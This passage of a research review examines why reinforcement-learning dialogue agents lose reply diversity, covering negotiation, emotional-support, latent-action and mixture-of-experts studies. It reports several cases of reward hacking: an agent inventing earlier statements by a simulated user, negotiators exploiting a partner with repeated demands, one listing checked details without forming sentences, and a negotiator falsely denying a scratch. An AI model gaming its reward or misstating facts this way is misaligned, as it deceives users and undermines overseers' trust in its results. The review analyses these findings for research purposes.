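Jaques and colleagues then trained eight agents, each on one reward signal, all with the KL penalty and Ψ-learning. This experiment comes closest to testing whether a "single objective" reduces diversity, if the phrase means only one criterion.

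| Only signal in the reward | Diversity |
|---|---|
| User's laughter | 2.33 |
| Similarity to the user's message | 2.37 |
| Users' votes on replies | 2.91 |
| Improvement in the user's sentiment | 2.98 |
| Length of the conversation | 3.02 |
| Words written by the user | 3.04 |
| User's positive sentiment | 3.23 |
| Questions asked by the agent | 3.31 |

Six of the eight agents had higher diversity ratings than Ψ-learning with the combined reward, which scored 2.82. The margins of error are about 0.5 in each direction, so most of these differences could be chance, but there is no sign that combining criteria made replies more varied. The agent rewarded for asking questions had the highest diversity rating even though it had learned to favour one intent, so raters seem to have responded to something other than the range of intents.

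*Learning as Conversation* (2022) trained a teaching agent and found that rewarding only the amount of information it covered made its conversations less coherent. Rewarding coverage and coherence together worked better, though both measure quality rather than diversity.

### CHAI and the effect of selection

Verma and colleagues trained GPT-2 to imitate haggling dialogues, without reinforcement learning, and trained a separate Q-function to predict how well a reply would turn out. The reward was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, or −20 if the negotiation ended in rejection.

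Verma and colleagues' agent, CHAI, negotiates with buyers. When a buyer writes, GPT-2 generates five possible messages and the program draws five possible prices. The Q-function scores all 25 combinations, and the agent picks one by softmax sampling. Verma and colleagues adopted this method because always taking the highest score gave less varied replies. In their user study, 16 people rated fluency, coherence, relevance and human likeness, but not repetition.

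Always choosing the highest-scoring message can narrow an agent's replies even though its language model stays the same. Suppose 20% of the messages GPT-2 proposes stress the item's good condition, and these always score higher than the others at the same price. The agent will stress the item's condition whenever at least one of the five proposed messages does, which happens 67% of the time. If these messages have a Q-value 1 higher than the rest, using softmax sampling instead reduces their share to 34%. A difference of 1 in the reward corresponds to a tenth of the list price.

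Designers can reverse this kind of narrowing by changing the selection rule, because GPT-2 still generates the same range of messages. Narrowing caused by training is harder to undo, since a kind of reply that has become very rare in the language model's output may never appear among the candidates.

Lewis and colleagues tested training and selection separately on their negotiation task, but measured resemblance to human language, not diversity. For selection, the agent wrote ten candidate messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message whose continuations had the highest average score. To measure resemblance, they ranked 2,083 human messages by how strongly each agent favoured them and noted the position of the message that a person had sent. Lower numbers in the table mean closer agreement with people.

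| Training | Ordinary sampling | Selection by expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 522 | 844 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 518 | 860 |

The method of selecting replies moved the agent much further from human choices than training did. Lewis and colleagues added rounds of imitation training during reinforcement learning to keep the agent close to human language, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result is a reason to record how an agent picks its replies before attributing their lack of variety to training.

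The original CHAI paper doesn't support the suggestion by Gupta and colleagues that reward hacking or a single objective made CHAI's replies less varied. The nearest it comes to discussing reward hacking is a warning that agents trained against a model of a person may exploit the model's flaws and end up writing nonsense. Verma and colleagues used recorded conversations partly to avoid that problem. They also warn that nothing in the reward makes the agent truthful, which is a different problem from repetitiveness. In one conversation, CHAI tells a buyer that a device has a small scratch and later insists, "It is not scratched."

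Verma and colleagues compared five rewards. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal ranged from 34%, when only the sale price counted, to 90%, when they increased the penalty for rejection. These results show that the reward affects how the agent bargains, but Verma and colleagues didn't report reply diversity, so it's unclear whether the reward affects that too.

### Emotional support agents in 2025 and 2026

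Several recent projects train agents to comfort people in distress, where repeating the same kind of response can be a serious fault. *PEER* (2025) reports that replies became "increasingly repetitive" late in training. Its remedy lowers the reward for replies that resemble the conversation so far or other replies sampled for the same message, but makes an allowance for short remarks such as "hello".

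Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured repetition in more detail in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. They used a classifier to label each sentence with any of ten tactics, such as validating feelings, giving advice and asking questions. They then calculated "tactic stickiness", the probability that a tactic in one reply appears again in the next, which approximates the repetition of intents. In existing conversations, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 repeated tactics between 50% and 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human helpers. Embedding-based similarity between consecutive replies was almost the same for people and models, so it did not detect the difference.

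They then trained two small Qwen models with GRPO. One reward was a counselling quality score, and the other added a bonus to that score for using a different mix of tactics from the previous reply. The last column of the table gives the repetition rate expected if each reply used the same number of tactics but chose them at random.

| Agent | Words per reply | Tactics per reply | Repetition | Expected by chance |
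|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpers | 21 | 1.97 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, before training | 70 | 4.49 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Trained on quality | 199 | 6.43 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Trained on quality and novelty | 171 | 5.04 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 75 | 4.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Trained on quality | 205 | 6.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Trained on quality and novelty | 170 | 4.67 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

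Training on the quality reward increased repetition in both models, but this is weak evidence that the agents settled on favourite tactics. Their replies nearly tripled in length and contained about two more tactics each, so more overlap was inevitable. Relative to the repetition expected by chance, the agents repeated themselves slightly less after this training than before it. The novelty bonus had a clearer effect in the larger model, where repetition fell below the level expected by chance.

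Users may still find the longer replies repetitive, whatever the cause. Zhan and colleagues found that users were less willing to talk again to agents that repeated tactics more, though the correlation was modest (−0.29).

Other projects report changes in the mix of tactics without showing whether it narrowed. *RLVER* (2025) rewarded an agent for improving a user's emotion score and found that praise and "deep empathy" became much more frequent. The paper treats this as progress, since these replies had come to improve the score. It could also be the start of a collapse, depending on how evenly the agent used all its tactics before and after training. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) found that 16 steps of reinforcement learning raised the share of replies with more than one strategy from 7.05% to 12.50%. That makes individual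 replies broader, but broader replies can also overlap more with one another, as the longer replies of the Qwen models show.

The reward's design can also matter. *Echo-N1* (2025) compared two reward models for empathetic conversation. Training against a conventional one led to severe reward hacking, while training against a generative one that used reference answers kept the agent's entropy under control. Both supplied a single reward, so the number of objectives can't explain the difference.

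### An agent that asks everyone the same questions

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ask a new user five questions, such as whether they like humour or formal definitions, before answering a request. The agent receives a reward only at the end, based on how well its answer suits the user. Because the agent picks from a fixed list of topics, differences in wording don't affect the results.

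Bose and colleagues measured adaptivity, which is how often two users who gave different answers to the same question received different next questions. The table compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model given only instructions with the same model after GRPO training. A fit of 100% would equal that of an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

| Subject of the request | Adaptivity, instructions only | Adaptivity after training | Fit, instructions only | Fit after training |
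|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 17% | 21% | 22% | 71% |
| Competition mathematics | 29% | 0% | 29% | 76% |
| Social situations | 29% | 28% | 31% | 71% |
| Common sense | 22% | 22% | 18% | 55% |

In mathematics, the trained agent stopped adapting its questions to what users told it and asked everyone the same ones. Since the model had adapted its questions before training, this looks like collapse rather than a failure to discover the alternatives. In the other subjects, the agent adapted its questions little before training, and training hardly changed that. In one medical example, eight users with different preferences all received the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about.

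The fixed questions also hurt the agent's performance. A much simpler statistical method adapted its questions 39% of the time in mathematics and reached a fit of 80%. Bose and colleagues attribute the agent's behaviour to the reward, which came too late to show which questions had been useful. A fixed list that worked reasonably well for the average user was easier to learn.

*Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* (2026), which trained conversation partners for children learning English, also describes a loss of entropy and identifies the agent's first turn as prone to mode collapse. It penalises overlap among different replies to the same opening and, in later turns, overlap with the user's message and the agent's previous reply.

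### Simulated users and small models

Most of these agents learned from simulated users, which are cheap and available for thousands of conversations. The method has changed little since Lewis and colleagues kept their simulated partner fixed during training, and *MIMESIS* (2026) does the same. Such experiments can show that a reward narrows an agent's behaviour towards a particular partner, but the same behaviour may not succeed with people. The negotiator that combined reinforcement learning with selection reached a deal in 94% of its conversations with a simulated partner, but in only 57% of those with humans. People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to an agent that kept making the same demand.

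An overly agreeable simulated user can also encourage reward hacking. When Bose and colleagues used one that elaborated on every answer, the agent learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user responded as if it had made them.

If simulated users all behave alike, an agent has little reason to learn more than one approach. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) compared GPT-4o playing the user with a model trained to write like users. The specialised model produced more varied conversations, and the assistant did worse in them. Fine-tuning a simulated user on real dialogues does not guarantee variety. In *DIAL* (2025), the simulated user recovered lexical diversity only after further training in which it competed against a model that tried to detect it.

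Recorded conversations avoid these problems, but they don't make an agent deal with the consequences of its own earlier replies. Zhan and colleagues, for example, tested each reply against a fixed history written by people. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) mathematically analyses training on recorded conversations and training with a simulated user. Training on recordings introduces errors that compound as the agent's behaviour departs from the recorded replies. Training with a simulated user removes that source of error, but the simulator's inaccuracies accumulate quadratically, so doubling the length of a conversation could make their effect four times as large.

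Small models make controlled comparisons affordable. Jaques and colleagues could train eight agents that differed only in their reward, which would be very expensive with a leading commercial model. Such comparisons are good evidence that a particular reward can cause a change, but poor evidence of how large the change would be elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues gave two models from the same family the same training, but the novelty bonus cut repetition by a quarter from its level before training in the larger model and left it unchanged in the smaller one.

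## Experiments with agents that choose an intent before they speak

Reinforcement learning that adjusts every word of a reply can damage an agent's language as well as make its replies less varied, as Lewis and colleagues found with their negotiators. Some researchers have therefore split the agent into two parts. Reinforcement learning trains only the first part, which decides what the reply should do or picks from a list of finished replies. The second part is a language model that puts the decision into words. It learns by imitation and then stays fixed, so the reward can't distort it.

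### Latent variables and posterior collapse

The earliest agents of this kind drew a set of numbers at random before replying, instead of choosing from a list of intents. In *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016) criticized dialogue models whose only randomness is in drawing each word given the words before it, because nothing then settles the topic or aim of a reply in advance. Their model, VHRED, first draws a latent variable, a list of numbers that doesn't appear in the training data, and then generates the reply word by word with those numbers as an extra input. They expected the latent variable to represent broad choices such as topic or sentiment.

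During training, a second network looks at the recorded reply and proposes a latent variable for it. The objective for each reply is

log p(reply | z) − KL(q‖p)

where z is the latent variable, q is the distribution proposed by the network that sees the reply, and p is the distribution the agent has to use in conversation, when no reply exists yet. The first term rewards accurate prediction of the reply, and the second penalises q for differing from p.

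Models trained this way often learn to ignore z, which is called posterior collapse. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines it as a state in which the distribution of z is the same whatever the text. Suppose half of all replies are compliments and half are questions. If z determines which kind the decoder (the part that produces the words) generates, the log-probability of the recorded reply rises by 0.69. But q has to differ from p to carry that information, and the penalty for this is also 0.69. The gain and the penalty cancel, so the model scores no better than if the decoder ignored z and determined the kind of reply through its first few words.

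In posterior collapse, the agent ignores z. This is different from mode collapse because the agent can still vary its replies by sampling words. Reinforcement learning that adjusts only z would have no effect on such an agent.

Researchers have tried many remedies. Serban and colleagues removed a quarter of the preceding words from the decoder's input and phased in the KL penalty. *DialogVED* (2022) stops rewarding the model for reducing the penalty below a set level, and trains z to predict which words the reply contains, regardless of their order. *Dior-CVAE* (2023) randomly hides parts of the conversation from the decoder, which makes z more useful. *Variational Hierarchical Dialog Autoencoder for Dialog State Tracking Data Augmentation* (2020) comes closer to an explicit intent by using separate latent variables for the speaker, the speaker's goal, the state of the dialogue and the wording.

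Human judges rated how appropriate VHRED's replies were, not how varied. For short Twitter conversations, they preferred VHRED to a similar model without the latent variable by 42% to 32%, but preferred a simpler network to VHRED by 43% to 32%.

### Latent actions in negotiation

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi applied reinforcement learning to the latent variable itself, using the book, hat and ball negotiations of Lewis and colleagues. In their best version for this task, a "latent action" consists of ten variables with 20 values each, which allows about ten trillion combinations. Imitation training teaches the agent to pick a latent action and express it in words, and reinforcement learning then changes only how the agent picks the action.

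They compared this agent with one that applied reinforcement learning to every word, with imitation updates mixed in as in the original study. The table shows how many different messages each agent used in the test negotiations.

| Agent | Different messages | Perplexity on human messages | Average points | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reinforcement learning | 109 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% |
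| Word-level, after | 5 | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% |
| Latent actions, before | 58 | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% |
| Latent actions, after | 202 | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% |

The word-level agent learned that its simulated partner would give in to repeated demands for the hat and the ball, and the number of different messages it used fell from 109 to five. The agent with latent actions earned almost as many points and more than tripled its number of messages.

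This is unusually direct evidence about reply diversity, because Zhao and colleagues measured both agents before and after training on the same reward. However, they counted distinct wordings, and an agent could word the same few demands in 202 ways. The transcripts they read suggest some variety in meaning too, since the agent asked about its partner's preferences, proposed different splits and sometimes insisted on a particular item. Another limitation is that both agents negotiated only with a simulated partner.

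This result depended on the latent actions and also on a penalty, applied during imitation training, for using some of them much more than others. Without that penalty, the policy had very low entropy when reinforcement learning began, and its best score was 4.23 points instead of 7.27. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower score to a lack of exploration.

In a second task, answering requests about trains, hotels and similar services, training with latent actions preserved fluency better than word-level training. Both methods raised the success rate to about 79%, but perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11 with word-level training and only from 4.05 to 5.22 with latent actions. The word-level agent had learned to list train numbers and other details that the scoring program checked for, whether or not they formed a sentence. Zhao and colleagues did not report the diversity of replies on this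 task.

### Training the intent and the wording together

Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, moved from negotiation to casual conversation. They trained VHRED on 109,000 Reddit conversations and then applied reinforcement learning at two levels: a "manager" that picks the latent variable and a "worker" that picks the words. The reward adjusts both, so this method does not protect the wording from the reward as latent actions do. The agent practised by talking to a fixed copy of itself.

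People then chatted with the agents and rated the diversity of each conversation on a seven-point scale. The table compares training only at the word level with training at both levels.

| Reward | Word level only | Both levels |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the user's message | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| Positive sentiment | 3.90 | 4.32 |
| Low toxicity | 4.06 | 4.34 |
| Little repetition of earlier words | 4.28 | 4.41 |
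| Asking questions | 2.45 | 4.47 |
| All five combined | 3.67 | 4.26 |

The gap in diversity is widest for the question reward. The word-level agent learned to ask one question over and over, which earned the reward every time. The two-level agent earned less of this reward, so it may be more diverse partly because it optimised the reward less thoroughly. A fairer test would compare the agents at equal reward, as the negotiation experiment nearly did.

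With the combined reward, the two-level agent scored 4.26 for diversity, close to the 4.43 that VHRED scored before reinforcement learning. The word-level agent fell to 3.67. Saleh and colleagues give no margins of error for these ratings, so the difference between 4.26 and 4.43 may be due to chance.

They combined the rewards partly because a mixture should be harder to exploit than a single criterion. The mixture avoided the extreme repetition seen with the question reward, but it did not otherwise make conversations more diverse. Its scores of 3.67 and 4.26 are almost the same as the averages for the five separate rewards, 3.71 and 4.24. The earlier ratings by Jaques and colleagues are consistent with this.

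Saleh and colleagues also tried alternating between training the manager and the worker, and stopped the worker's updates from affecting the manager. This version scored only 3.61 for diversity and did worse on quality too. The reward still changed the wording, so the result isn't evidence against a fixed decoder.

### The mixture-of-experts agent

In *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management*, Chow, Tulepbergenov and colleagues (2022) replaced unlabelled latent actions with experts that have named intents. They objected that reinforcement learning forces designers to combine every desirable quality of a conversation into one number, using weights chosen by hand. Their experts supply replies with different qualities, so the reward has to describe only the goal of the conversation.

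#### The general model

The first step is to train a general language model, called the primitive. It converts the conversation into a list of numbers, draws a latent variable from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on those numbers, and decodes the latent variable into a reply. As with VHRED, training uses a second distribution that also depends on the recorded reply.

The main change is a weaker KL penalty. In the example with compliments and questions, using the latent variable raised the log-probability by 0.69 but added a penalty of 0.69, so there was no net gain. Giving the penalty a weight of 0.1 reduces it to 0.07, so using the latent variable now improves the objective. Chow and colleagues wanted each kind of reply to have its own region of the latent space, so that an expert could later specialise by drawing from one region.

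The weaker penalty also has a drawback, because it lets the latent variables that the decoder receives in training differ more from those it receives in conversation. Zhao and colleagues had found that such a mismatch can be serious even at the full penalty. Before reinforcement learning, one of their negotiators trained with the full penalty used 115 different messages, twice as many as a version without the mismatch, but its perplexity was 80, compared with 5.35 for that version.

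Chow and colleagues built four versions of the primitive and compared them with VHRED and an ordinary Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They trained the models on Reddit conversations and, separately, on film dialogue. For each of 100 test conversations, they generated 25 replies and computed a diversity score from sentence embeddings. Like the Vendi score, it reflects how the variation divides among independent directions. It ranges from 0, when all the embeddings point the same way, to a maximum of 1.

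| Model | Diversity, Reddit | Perplexity, Reddit | Diversity, films | Perplexity, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.091 | 21 | 0.060 | 70 |
| VHRED | 0.11 | 89 | 0.095 | 102 |
| MoE-1 | 0.078 | 29 | 0.073 | 76 |
| MoE-2 | 0.15 | 42 | 0.12 | 45 |
| MoE-3 | 0.093 | 44 | 0.11 | 78 |
| MoE-4 | 0.17 | 52 | 0.16 | 60 |

On Reddit, MoE-4 was the most diverse model, but it predicted human replies much less well than the Transformer. Its perplexity was 52, compared with 21 for the Transformer, so on average it gave each recorded word roughly 40% of the probability that the Transformer did. Chow and colleagues describe this as little loss of accuracy, which seems generous. The comparison also has only one data point per model, so it can't show whether the Transformer would become as diverse at a higher sampling temperature. The film results are stronger, because MoE-2 and MoE-4 beat the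 Transformer on both diversity and perplexity.

The sample replies illustrate the scores. After a Reddit user wrote that things had been good, MoE-1 gave five versions of "but my outlook on life is still meh", while MoE-4's five replies included "i'm so happy for you" and "can you describe what happened?"

Chow and colleagues credit the diversity of MoE-2 and MoE-4 to the design of their networks, but the entropy target used in training may be a simpler explanation. Training included a term that held the entropy of the internal representation near a target, which was 1.0 for MoE-2 and MoE-4 but only 0.1 for the other two versions. The two versions with the higher target were the most diverse on both datasets.

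#### The experts

The second step is to create nine experts. Each one shares the primitive's encoder and decoder and differs only in the distribution it draws its latent variable from. Six experts have an emotional tone: positive, negative, joyful, optimistic, angry or sad. The other three match the user's mood, ask questions or move away from the topic.

An automatic score defines each intent. The question score, for example, is 1 if the reply contains a question word and a question mark, and 0 otherwise. The expert draws a latent variable, the fixed decoder turns it into a reply, and training makes latent variables more likely if their replies score above average. This is also reinforcement learning, but it uses only the reply's own score, not the rest of the conversation.

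The experts learned their intents fairly well even though the decoder stayed fixed. On Reddit, MoE-4's question expert scored 0.91, compared with 0.99 for a Transformer trained only on that score. PPLM, an existing method for steering language models, reached only 0.21.

#### The dialogue manager

In the third step, the dialogue manager learns to choose among the replies that the experts and the primitive generate. Its input includes these candidate replies as well as the conversation, whereas the managers in earlier hierarchical methods chose an intent without access to its wording. Its choice is also much easier than that of a word-level agent, which must select from thousands of words at every step.

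The reward depends on the user's next message. Three quarters of it is the message's sentiment, and one quarter is the improvement over the user's earlier sentiment. Chow and colleagues trained the manager in three ways:

- Deep Q-learning (DQN) estimates the return of each candidate from recorded conversations.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does the same but holds down the scores of candidates relative to the primitive's reply, to avoid overrating replies missing from the record.
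- Model-based training first builds a simulated user from the records, then learns from new conversations with it.

In the tests, the agents held conversations of up to five turns with DialoGPT, a language model that simulated the user. The last column shows how improbable the agents' replies were according to DialoGPT, so lower numbers suggest more natural language.

| Agent trained on Reddit | User sentiment | Perplexity of replies |
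|---|---|---|
| MoE-4 primitive, no manager | −0.05 | 81 |
| MoE-4 with DQN | 0.04 | 79 |
| MoE-4 with CQL | 0.09 | 75 |
| MoE-4 with model-based training | 0.12 | 83 |
| Transformer, word-level reinforcement learning | −0.26 | 169 |
| Transformer with a KL penalty | 0.03 | 109 |
| Two-level method of Saleh and colleagues | 0.05 | 135 |

The perplexity results support keeping the reward from changing an agent's wording. Choosing among finished replies left perplexity about the same as the primitive agent's, and all the agents whose language the reward could change had higher perplexity.

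The sentiment scores are harder to interpret because the agents differed in reward as well as design. The managers were rewarded only for improving the user's mood, while the three comparison agents were also rewarded for features of their own replies, such as asking questions. On film dialogue, CQL scored highest, at 0.17, while DQN scored −0.17, slightly below the primitive alone.

Chow and colleagues measured diversity only for the primitive, the general model. They showed that a varied general model can supply the experts, but they did not measure whether the finished agent's replies are varied.

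### Training the manager on recorded conversations

Gupta and colleagues kept this design, using the MoE-2 version, and concentrated on the manager. They studied how to learn from recorded conversations which of the 50 candidate replies at each turn would lead to the highest return.

#### Four learning methods

The experiments began with implicit Q-learning (IQL). Alongside the Q-function, IQL estimates V, the return that a good reply could achieve at a given point in the conversation. Ordinary Q-learning would set V to the highest Q among all possible replies, but the reply with that Q may be one that never appears in the training data and whose Q is too high.

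IQL avoids the search by fitting V to the upper end of the Q-values of recorded replies. It weights the squared error nine times as heavily when V is below a Q-value as when V is above it. If half the comparable replies have a Q of 1 and half have a Q of 2, V is 1.9, close to the Q of the better replies. IQL then sets each Q to the immediate reward plus the discounted V of the next turn, and repeats.

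IQL learns without using the experts' candidates. Gupta and colleagues devised three methods that do take the experts into account:

- **Stochastic-action IQL (SAIQL)** fits V to the Q-values of replies that the ten models propose, so that it reflects the choices the agent will really have.
- **Follow-the-Leading-Expert (FtLE)** estimates a separate return for each expert, on the assumption that this expert will handle the rest of the conversation. It assigns each recorded reply to the expert most likely to have produced it, and learns that expert's values from those replies.
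- **MoE-VRL** estimates the return from using a given expert now and the best available expert at each later turn. It then scores the candidates with the value estimates of the expert that looks best.

In each case, the agent chooses its reply by softmax sampling on the resulting scores.

#### Returns and human ratings

The table shows average returns over 100 conversations with DialoGPT. "One-step reward" is an agent trained with a discount factor of zero, so it considers only the user's next message. EnsQ learns several estimates of Q and uses the lowest to guard against overrating replies.

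| Method | Reddit | Films |
|---|---|---|
| One-step reward | 4.30 ± 0.16 | 1.30 ± 0.17 |
| EnsQ | 4.06 ± 0.25 | 0.21 ± 0.21 |
| IQL | 4.25 ± 0.12 | 1.47 ± 0.15 |
| SAIQL | 4.65 ± 0.06 | 2.61 ± 0.24 |
| FtLE | 4.59 ± 0.07 | 3.51 ± 0.19 |
| MoE-VRL | 4.46 ± 0.10 | 3.62 ± 0.17 |

These returns cannot be on the scale the paper describes, which has a maximum of 3.36. The ranking of the methods may still be informative.

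One-step reward maximisation did as well as IQL on both datasets. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the standard methods may not have been planning ahead. They believe the three expert-aware methods did plan, because these beat the one-step agent, by a clear margin on film dialogue. But they did not test an expert-aware agent that looked only one step ahead, so the gain could come from training with the experts rather than from planning.

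All these figures come from agents that used an additional model to predict the user's next message when scoring candidates. Without that model, IQL's return on Reddit was only 0.53, so the added prediction mattered far more than the choice of learning method.

Gupta and colleagues also collected about 600 ratings from 80 people, who read finished conversations between the agents and the simulated user rather than talking to the agents themselves. They rated fluency (whether the sentences made sense) and sentiment (whether the conversation had a positive tone) from 0 to 1, but did not rate diversity. FtLE scored highest, at 0.88 for fluency and 0.76 for sentiment. IQL scored 0.84 and 0.72, and with about 100 ratings per agent, those gaps are within the margin of error. SAIQL had the highest simulated return on Reddit but scored only 0.57 for sentiment, below IQL, so success with the simulated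 user did not reliably predict people's judgments.

### Whether the finished agents stay varied

Gupta and colleagues report embedding diversity and distinct-n, but again only for the primitive. Their evidence about trained agents is a count of which expert supplied the reply at each of about 200 turns, for agents trained on film dialogue. They compared each agent's counts with perfectly even use of all ten models by calculating the KL divergence between the two. For ten models, this divergence converts directly into an effective number:

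effective number of experts = 10 × exp(−KL)

If three experts each supplied 30% of replies and the other seven shared the remaining 10%, the divergence would be 0.79 and the effective number 4.5.

EnsQ relied heavily on a few experts, while IQL and MoE-VRL used them more evenly, with a much lower divergence. A manager can therefore keep using many experts after reinforcement learning, but the design doesn't guarantee this, since EnsQ had the same experts. Expert-aware training wasn't necessary either, because IQL's choices were fairly even without it.

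Using the experts evenly does not explain good performance either. IQL drew on a range of experts, as MoE-VRL did, but its return on film dialogue was less than half as high. Perfectly even use would also be a strange goal for a conversational agent, since the experts in dejection, rage and sorrow would then supply 30% of its replies. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an even distribution may not be the best one.

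#### What an expert count can miss

Like other pooled scores, the count combines turns from different conversations, so it cannot detect mode collapse in the strict sense. To detect it, researchers would have to run the agent many times on the same conversation and count the experts each time.

In the printed conversations, IQL and FtLE gave word-for-word the same first reply to all eight sample openings from Reddit, even though they use different learning methods. For example, both answered "It truly is incredible" with "Is this an amazing gift for your dad?" Two agents that drew independently from 50 fresh candidates would hardly ever agree so often. The candidates may have varied very little, or both managers may have strongly preferred the same ones. The two runs may also have used the same random numbers, in which case the match would not be evidence about diversity.

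Counting experts can also exaggerate the variety of intents. In one turn that Chow and colleagues printed, the joy expert and the optimism expert proposed the same two sentences, one of them "i just enjoy playing music, and i'm happy for myself". The count would assign that sentence a different intent depending on which expert supplied it. A separate classifier that labelled the sent replies would avoid this problem.

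Finally, a manager that gives its candidates similar Q-values will use its experts evenly, whether or not it has learned when each one is useful. Chow and colleagues report the Q-values of all 20 candidates for several turns. In one of them, softmax sampling on the unscaled values would choose the top reply only 10% of the time. It would choose replies from the positive, joyful and optimistic experts 35% of the time, hardly more than their 30% share of the candidates.

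In the printed conversations, however, the agent always sent the top-scoring candidate. Five of its six Reddit replies came from those three cheerful experts, as one might expect from a reward based on the user's mood. Six replies chosen for publication are weak evidence, but they show how a manager could narrow an agent's intents while the experts kept proposing varied candidates. Whether a manager does this depends partly on the selection rule, as with CHAI.

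#### Narrowing within an intent

Each expert is also trained to maximise a score, so its replies may narrow as well. This is an inference from the theory, as neither paper measures diversity within an expert. The experts' objective doesn't reward variety or penalise moving away from the primitive. If "good for you" scores slightly higher for optimism than other phrases, training favours it. The question score is less likely to favour one reply, since any properly formed question earns the full point, but random drift could still make some questions much more common than others.

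The samples from Chow and colleagues fit this prediction. Six of nine Reddit replies from MoE-4's optimism expert begin with "good", as in "good for you" or "good one", while none of the 25 sample replies from the MoE-4 primitive does. Six of nine replies from MoE-2's question expert begin with "how did you", though it could ask questions without starting most of them with the same three words. The samples are small, and the experts and the primitive answered different messages, so a proper test would give both the same messages and compare many replies.

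If experts do narrow in this way, an agent could use all ten equally often and still give only a few typical replies. The decoder could still produce a wider range, because training the experts does not change it.

#### Missing comparisons and replication

A direct test of the diversity claim would be to train agents with and without experts on the same reward and measure how diverse their replies are before and after training. Zhao and colleagues made this kind of comparison for latent actions, but counted messages rather than intents.

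No one appears to have independently replicated the mixture-of-experts results. Chow and colleagues say legal concerns prevented them from releasing their code. The follow-up by Gupta and colleagues shares four authors with the original and uses the same datasets and simulated user. Its language models have only tens of millions of parameters, which Gupta and colleagues name as a limitation. Many of the printed replies barely make sense, so it is hard to tell useful variety from noise. Larger language models can write out an intent in ordinary words before they reply, which removes the need to train a separate expert for each intent.

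## Comparisons of language models before and after each training stage

Researchers can find out which stage of training narrows an assistant's replies by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each stage. They can sample replies from the checkpoints before and after a stage to measure how much variety that stage removed. The first checkpoint is the base model, which has had only pretraining.

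### Reward training compared with imitation

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, an early comparison, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They first used supervised fine-tuning on about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries, then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model against that reward using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty weight of 0.05.

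For each of 500 posts, researchers sampled 16 summaries from each model. They measured diversity among summaries of the same post (per-input) and among summaries of different posts (across-input).

Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the diversity of replies to the same input, as measured by expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) and embedding distance, but a measure based on natural language inference (NLI) barely changed. Diversity across inputs also fell, but by much less.

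To separate the effect of the reward from that of the training, one experiment used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries written by the supervised model, without training the language model further. Across inputs, the chosen summaries were at least as varied as the supervised model's ordinary output on EAD and embedding distance, so the reward model's preferences don't fully explain the loss of diversity across inputs. The main comparison of outputs for the same input didn't include this method, so the larger loss of diversity found there hasn't been checked in the same way.

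The experiment is good evidence that training on a learned preference reward can make replies less varied. It can't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed, because the comparison starts with the supervised model.

In initial tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between the supervised and reward-trained models. They suspected that their measures were at fault, because these suit outputs of about a sentence. Another possible explanation is that the supervised model's replies were already narrow before reward training began, since for this task it had learned from an OpenAI model's answers instead of human writing.

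A heavier KL penalty lowered both performance and per-input diversity, although in theory it should keep a model closer to its starting point.

### Thirteen checkpoints of one model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 7-billion-parameter checkpoints of Olmo 3, including the base model, on 15 tasks that ranged from programming to story writing. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, the Instruct models answer directly, and the six RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

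The table shows semantic diversity, measured by embedding distance, at each training stage. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The largest loss of diversity in both of the longer lineages came from supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to the training data. Think learned from about 2.3 million answers written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it imitated a fairly narrow range of replies.

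The 38% loss for Instruct is a net figure. Instruct started from the Think model that had already lost 62%, and a second round of supervised fine-tuning on 2.2 million examples from more sources restored 24 percentage points. This suggests that broader data can restore variety but doesn't prove it, because the new examples also left out the reasoning and covered different tasks. DPO then reduced variety more in Instruct than in Think, perhaps because Instruct had more of it left.

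The averages conceal large differences between tasks.

| Task | Think: supervised | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: supervised | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | +6 | −61 | −2 | −1 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| Story writing | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
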